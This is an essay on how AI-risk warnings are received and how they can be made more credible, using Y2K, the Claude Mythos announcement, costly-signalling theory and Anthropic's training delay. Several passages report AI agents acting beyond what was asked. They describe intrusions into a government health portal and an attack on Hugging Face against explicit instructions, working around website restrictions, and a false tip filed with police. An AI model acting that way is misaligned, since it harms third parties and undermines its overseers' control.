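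A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers warned that the programs would mistake 2000 for 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on repairs. Little went wrong when 2000 arrived, and people have cited the episode as a false alarm ever since. In *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, Strom (2026) links to his earlier post comparing fear of AI to this episode, though he adds that AI has real dangers, such as control of information.

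The economist John Quiggin made the serious case against spending on Y2K repairs in *The Y2K Scare* (2005). Countries and small businesses that did little to prepare also had few problems, which suggests that much of the work was unnecessary. But some of them may have benefited from software that others had already repaired, or relied less on computers. There were also real failures, such as a hospital computer in Sheffield that miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for 154 pregnant women because of the date. The danger was probably real but smaller than the loudest warnings implied.

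A quiet outcome is hard to interpret because what it shows about the danger depends on whether people prepared. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and that a real danger causes a disaster 90% of the time when nobody prepares and 10% of the time when people do. If nothing happens, the person should lower the estimate to about 9% if nobody prepared, but only to about 47% if everyone did.

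### How people received the Mythos warning

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a useful test because people took positions before the security incidents of that summer and autumn.

Some thought the warning was mainly publicity. Capital Brief had admired it as marketing copy, and *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some analysts dismissed such limited releases as a way to create hype. *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wondered whether Anthropic simply lacked the computing power to serve everyone. The company had been having frequent outages.

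Others accepted what Mythos could do but doubted that it mattered much. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that finding flaws had never been the problem. "We actually have a pile of them that we just don’t fix," he said. According to Anthropic's announcement, over 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unrepaired. CRN's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Won’t ‘Reshape Cybersecurity’* (2026) agreed that the model would upend the work of finding and managing flaws, but pointed out that security companies do many other things and argued that the investors who sold their shares that week were making a mistake.

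*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie, takes the warning seriously but finds it incomplete. It calls Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back "evidence of seriousness". The model had turned flaws in a web browser into 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model managed two. But Anthropic hadn't said how often Mythos reported flaws that didn't exist. If a model raises thousands of false alarms, experts still have to sort through them, so outsiders couldn't tell how dangerous Mythos was.

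They also had reason to doubt that Mythos was unique. The security firm AISLE showed that small, freely available models could detect some of the same flaws when given the faulty pieces of code. But Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part was finding those pieces among millions of lines. Most of the experts Nolan described thought that AI attacks had reached a dangerous point with or without Mythos. This is an odd way to play down a product, because it implies that the danger is more widespread.

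### What the later incidents show

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May and June. In one, an agent got into an Australian government health portal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude also took unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the effects minimal.

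These cases support the people who said in April that the capability was real and that other companies would have it. They make it hard to argue that the whole subject was invented for marketing. They don't show that Mythos itself was as dangerous as Anthropic said, or settle Schneier's question about false alarms.

They also differ from the danger most people discussed in April, that criminals and hostile governments would use AI to attack banks or power grids. In the cases OpenAI and Anthropic described, the companies' own agents went further than anyone had asked. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute came close to anticipating this when he told Nolan that the worry was less the coding skill than the autonomy, because an agent might pursue a goal in ways its operator never intended.

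Andreessen's suggestion now looks weaker as a general explanation. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone but restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations, although its announcement describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. A shortage of computing power wouldn't explain restricting only one of them, but it could still have influenced the April decision.

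Lindner's point about repairs has held up better. Gebru and Bender (2026), in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, argue that the summer's hacking cases resulted from poor security, and that talk of a "rogue model" shifts the blame from the company to its product. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026) gives journalists similar advice. Both articles play down the AI while urging readers to be more vigilant about the company. The AI's capability still matters, because unrepaired flaws become more dangerous when an agent can search for them cheaply, day and night.

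By October some sceptics were warning about AI themselves. Marcus published a post saying that American banks were "taking hits from AI agents" and asking what might come next. Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, accused him of mixing different kinds of reports and using ambiguity to frighten people. This came within two years of another writer's accusation that Marcus made readers too comfortable.

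The incidents also suggest that carelessness has causes other than underrating AI. OpenAI and Anthropic believe in AI's power more than almost anyone. Yet *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government didn't learn of the June breach until September. Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Competition gives companies reasons to rush testing and delay reporting, even when they take AI's power seriously.

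The Mythos warning will look exaggerated if no wave of attacks on hospitals and power grids follows, but that would be weak evidence against it, because about 40 organisations were repairing their software while the model was restricted. Kapoor and Narayanan called this repair programme important but insufficient. The time for repairs may already be running out. On 16 October the research group Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download are six to seven months behind the best in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). If the estimate applies to Mythos Preview, such models reached its April level in October or November. Lindner had expected that to take a year or two.

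### How quickly deflation goes out of date

A statement that plays AI down can become misleading by the time people read it, even if it was accurate when written. In autumn 2025 the magazine n+1, quoted in Transformer, predicted that AI's improvement, "already slowing", would stall. Three much better models came out within weeks. Gebru and Bender wrote in 2026 that AI's mathematical results that summer were less new than they looked. But in September 25 winners of the Fields Medal accepted that AI can now solve major problems, in a declaration that attacked the AI companies. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

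Biology is a more worrying case, because a reader who relies on an old result may fail to guard against a serious danger. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. This was much better evidence than test scores, such as those from a study Bregman cites in which a chatbot outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. Answering questions isn't the same as doing the work, and Narayanan and Kapoor had argued for years that such tests exaggerate AI's practical usefulness.

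But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Suppose one novice in ten would complete the tasks without AI. With about 76 people in each group, the AI group's success rate would have to be nearly 20% for the difference to reach two standard errors. If AI had raised the rate by half, to 15%, the trial would usually not have detected it.

The models were also about half a year old when the results appeared. In September 2026 Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* treated that newer model as reaching the lower of the company's two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons that already exist. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers new kinds of weapon. The September judgement is consistent with the trial because it concerns a stronger model, and because a company may treat a threshold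 as reached when it can no longer rule the danger out, even if it hasn't shown that novices succeed more often.

Someone who read in February that AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory would have been correctly informed about the models of mid-2025. By September, a laboratory supplier deciding whether to screen its orders more strictly needed to know about newer models, which had come out too recently for anyone to have designed, run and published a trial of that kind.

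## Ways to warn that advertise less

People who warn about AI can choose what to promise along with a warning, who can check it, how to word it and whom to tell first, but they can't control what investors do with it. Researchers seem to have tested hardly any of these choices on warnings about AI, so the case for each rests on reasoning, a few real examples and experiments on other subjects.

### What makes a promise convincing

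The political science paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts from the old problem that a person can't credibly reveal what she privately knows if others know she has a reason to misrepresent it. An AI executive who says his own product frightens him has this problem. One solution is a costly signal, an act that an insincere speaker would lose too much by imitating.

A commitment shows sincerity only if it costs more than an insincere speaker would gain from it. Many expensive commitments fail this test. Suppose a reputation for safety would bring a company $5 billion through recruits, customers and a higher share price, and a sincere company also values the safety itself at $4 billion. An insincere company would still profit from any commitment that costs less than $5 billion, so only a commitment costing between $5 billion and $9 billion would be worthwhile for the sincere company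 alone.

| Cost of the commitment | Insincere company | Sincere company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $3 billion | Makes it and gains $2 billion | Makes it and gains $6 billion |
| $7 billion | Refuses, since it would lose $2 billion | Makes it and gains $2 billion |
| $10 billion | Refuses | Refuses, since it would lose $1 billion |

Only the $7 billion commitment lets an outsider distinguish the sincere company from the insincere one. In general, such a commitment must cost more than any company gains from being believed, but less than that gain plus the extra value a sincere company puts on safety.

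CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI companies in 2023. One of its examples was Anthropic's early decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable one. The delay was probably expensive, since ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot, though nobody knows how many of its users would have chosen Claude instead.

### What the training delay cost and achieved

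Anthropic's delay in November 2026 is harder to judge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the company's voluntary steps as a way to show that it believed in the laws he was proposing. He said the delay would give staff time to make the next model harder to steal and to improve its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

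Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the forecasting group estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reported the result in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic has put off one training run but hasn't stopped its research. Amodei wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale research would recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Both claims can be true because dangerous capabilities depend on a much longer run of research, so they could arrive only days late even if Anthropic's next model arrives a month late.

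Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei called this step an experiment and recommended that a future law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table compares Lifland's estimates with those in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

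| Step | Estimated effect | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay in training | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence 37 days later | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence 126 days later | Gould and Bostock |
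| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later | Lifland |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they don't independently confirm each other. Gould and Bostock explain that the waits gain little time because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Häggström (2026) was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. In September he had compared the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the proposed speed to 85 km/h.

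But an action that achieves little can still be expensive for the company, and only the expense matters for judging sincerity. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors would have weighed the reputation Anthropic might earn from the delay against the profits it might lose. If the delay pushed the shares up, they expected the company to gain overall, and an insincere chief executive would have been happy to announce it too. If the encryption rumours and the general rally caused the whole rise, the delay may have been a real sacrifice. Sincerity also depends on what Amodei expected when he made the decision. Chip shares had fallen after his September essay, so he had some reason to fear a bad reaction.

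Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, noted that a few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model. OpenAI's response reduced the disadvantage of waiting, because a company loses much less if its main rival waits too.

### The case that the steps still matter

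The figure of two to three days doesn't measure improved security, the main thing Anthropic said it wanted from the delay. If the extra weeks stop someone from stealing the model, the delay has been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But security work is a weak signal of sincerity, because an insincere company would also want to protect its most valuable property.

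Moving staff is harder to dismiss as promotion. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees from building more capable models to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now transferring more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The company loses their work on new products for as long as they stay in those roles. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches.

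Amodei argues more broadly that good practices spread. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. OpenAI's similar delay could be an example, or OpenAI may have had its own reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company has to stay near the front to lead others this way, and that staying there also speeds up the race to superintelligence. Lifland, who wants a much longer slowdown, still thinks the 14-day wait is worth having as practice.

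A voluntary pause is also better evidence of what a company's leaders want, because even an insincere company has to do something after an incident. No incident forced this decision. Both companies had paused some training in the summer, but only after their agents had attacked or intruded on other people's systems. A popular commentator, widely believed to work at OpenAI, wrote of those pauses, "Next time let's do it proactively" (Fortune, 2026).

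Governments and companies can still go back on their promises. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to destroy them. They note that an aggressive government could act restrained until it had the upper hand, then break its word, and that a government's intentions may change once it has that much power. An AI company could likewise give up six weeks now to earn trust and exploit that trust later, when it has more to gain. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened an earlier pledge to halt work on new models if they outpaced its safety measures, as Firstpost reported in *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

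### Letting outsiders check

On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would then have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it implies. A signal that is easy to fake fails the costly-signal condition, because an insincere company can send it without giving anything up.

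Outside evaluators could settle such a question if they could see the company's plans and talk to its staff. Amodei wants the law to give evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Anthropic has begun working with some on that basis. He had conceded in September that although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, welcomed this as support for her view that a long report isn't necessarily complete.

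The nonprofit METR has already done something similar. According to ABC News, Anthropic invited METR researchers to study internal data and interview staff. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier, and they attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

An investor would find that estimate very attractive. People with nothing to sell can advertise a product better than the company could when they confirm a claim about its capability. In the earlier example, an executive who profits from alarm could raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that a secret model can do something alarming only from 20% to 27%. Suppose an evaluator would confirm the claim 90% of the time if it's true and 5% of the time if it's false. Starting from the same 20%, the outsider should move to about 82%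 if the evaluator confirms the claim and about 3% if not. Outside evaluation is therefore a remedy for hype, but it won't stop an accurate warning from attracting money.

Using outside evaluators also has drawbacks. They see trade secrets, and a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can choose which ones to let in and when to stop. People who take this work may already be worried about AI, which could make them quicker to confirm an alarming result, although they wouldn't own shares in the company.

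### Disclosing what the speaker gains

A speaker could begin by saying what he owns and who pays him. This is easy and gives listeners information they need, but experiments on other topics suggest that they don't always use it well.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar, with advice from others who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high. When the guessers were told about this incentive, these advisers exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers corrected for only part of the exaggeration, and guessed worse than when they knew nothing about the adviser's pay.

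Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) found a stronger response among American doctors who read summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors trusted a trial less, and were less willing to prescribe the drug, when the summary said a drug company had funded the trial. This held for rigorous trials as well as poor ones. If AI warnings work the same way, disclosure would make people discount an executive's warning even when he has good evidence.

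Neither experiment was about AI, and in both the interest pointed in an obvious direction. An AI executive's interest changes with the audience, so a listener who hears "I own shares in this company" can't tell which way to correct for it. A useful disclosure would also include what the speaker is about to do, such as sell shares, raise money or lobby on a bill. Researchers and campaigners have interests to declare too, such as grants from foundations that fund work on AI risk, or a book to sell.

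### Wording

Leaving out the promises is the change with the best evidence behind it. Amodei opened his September essay by saying that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, good news about AI made people more willing to pay for a chatbot and bad news didn't, so when a warning opens with such a promise, much of its promotional effect probably comes from the promise. But readers deciding whether to slow AI down need to know what benefits they would give up.

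A speaker can also name a particular failure and the action they want taken. In campaigners' message tests, concrete harms did better than extinction, and search data fit that result. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Americans hardly ever searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. Searches had stayed rare even after the famous warnings of 2023. Describing a failure also usually advertises a product less than a forecast does, because it shows the product doing something its owner didn't want.

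Stating a capability's limits alongside its strengths should help in principle, but one recent case is discouraging. When Anthropic announced its encryption research, it said that the results had no practical consequences for today's security, according to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, but the company's shares kept their gains.

The least common practice is to say what would prove the warning wrong. Amodei's September warning about what a swarm of agents "might" do within six to twelve months gives a time frame, but the word "might" means it can't be proved wrong. In November he wrote that if Anthropic came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop", but he didn't say what evidence would persuade the company.

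Here is an invented warning of the vague kind:

> AI is becoming unimaginably powerful, and it could soon escape our control. We must act before it is too late.

An independent researcher could say this instead:

> This year, AI agents that OpenAI was testing went online against explicit instructions and attacked another company, Hugging Face. They were good at breaking into computers. They hurt nobody, and the attack doesn't show that such agents could resist a determined effort to shut them down. I think agents like these could do serious damage to a hospital or a bank by the end of 2027. Congress should require developers to run these tests on computers with no internet connection and to let outside inspectors check that they do. If the inspectors test every leading model in 2027 and no agent tries to break out, I will have been wrong about the danger. A foundation that funds work on AI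 risk pays my salary, and I own no AI shares.

Investors reading the second version would still learn that the agents were good at something. But it drops "unimaginably powerful", which no reader could check, and adds something legislators can vote on. Its test depends on how the agents behave, not on whether a disaster happens, so successful precautions can't make the warning look like a false alarm. But it is more than six times as long, and an editor with room for one sentence would probably keep the attack and cut the limits.

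### Whom to tell first

People who find a flaw in software commonly tell its maker before the public, often allowing about 90 days for a repair. Anthropic did something like this in April when it gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview. The affected parties could act on the warning, which is the best reason to give one. By contrast, the government learned of OpenAI's breach of the Australian health portal about three months late.

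Early private notice favours the organisations that receive it, and it can leak. Word of Mythos got out in March, and in November rumours about the encryption research were far more exciting than the research itself. Once a rumour is moving the share price, a company that wants to avoid advertising should publish the limits of its finding straight away, even if the details have to wait.

A company can also act on a risk before announcing that it has done so. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after the incidents it disclosed in July. Until the announcement, the pause couldn't improve the company's reputation among outsiders who didn't know about it.

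### Executives, researchers, campaigners and reporters

Executives have private information and the strongest motive to slant it, so better wording does little to make their warnings credible. Their best option is to give up control of something. Anthropic could, for example, let its outside evaluators decide in January whether security is good enough to start training. The company would give up more this way than by setting a date it can move by itself, and the commitment would be much harder to fake.

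An independent researcher already has some credibility and can lose it by overclaiming. The most valuable habits for her are stating the limits of her claims and saying in advance what would change her mind. She should also disclose who gives her access to models, because she may hesitate to criticise a company she depends on for that access.

Campaigners need a demand that people can remember. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The request is specific, and readers can see who is making it. But the statement also says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which gives investors a strong signal of capability, and it doesn't mention any specific failure of an AI system. A campaign with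 no product to protect could start with such a failure and leave out the forecast.

Reporters can do the checking that the others can't do for themselves. The basic questions are what the system did, who outside the company has confirmed it, what the speaker gains, and what the company has stopped doing. The last is easy to get wrong. Nolan's article on the November delay had a headline about a pause in the *release* of Anthropic's next model, but the company had postponed the start of the model's training. Readers could have thought that Anthropic was withholding a finished model because it was too dangerous to release.

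Reporters can also tell readers when a company doesn't answer their questions. Scientific American asked Anthropic how a brake on AI development would work and what it thought of the criticism that it overstated its systems' abilities. The magazine reported that the company hadn't responded, and quoted a mathematician, Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call to slow down was genuine.
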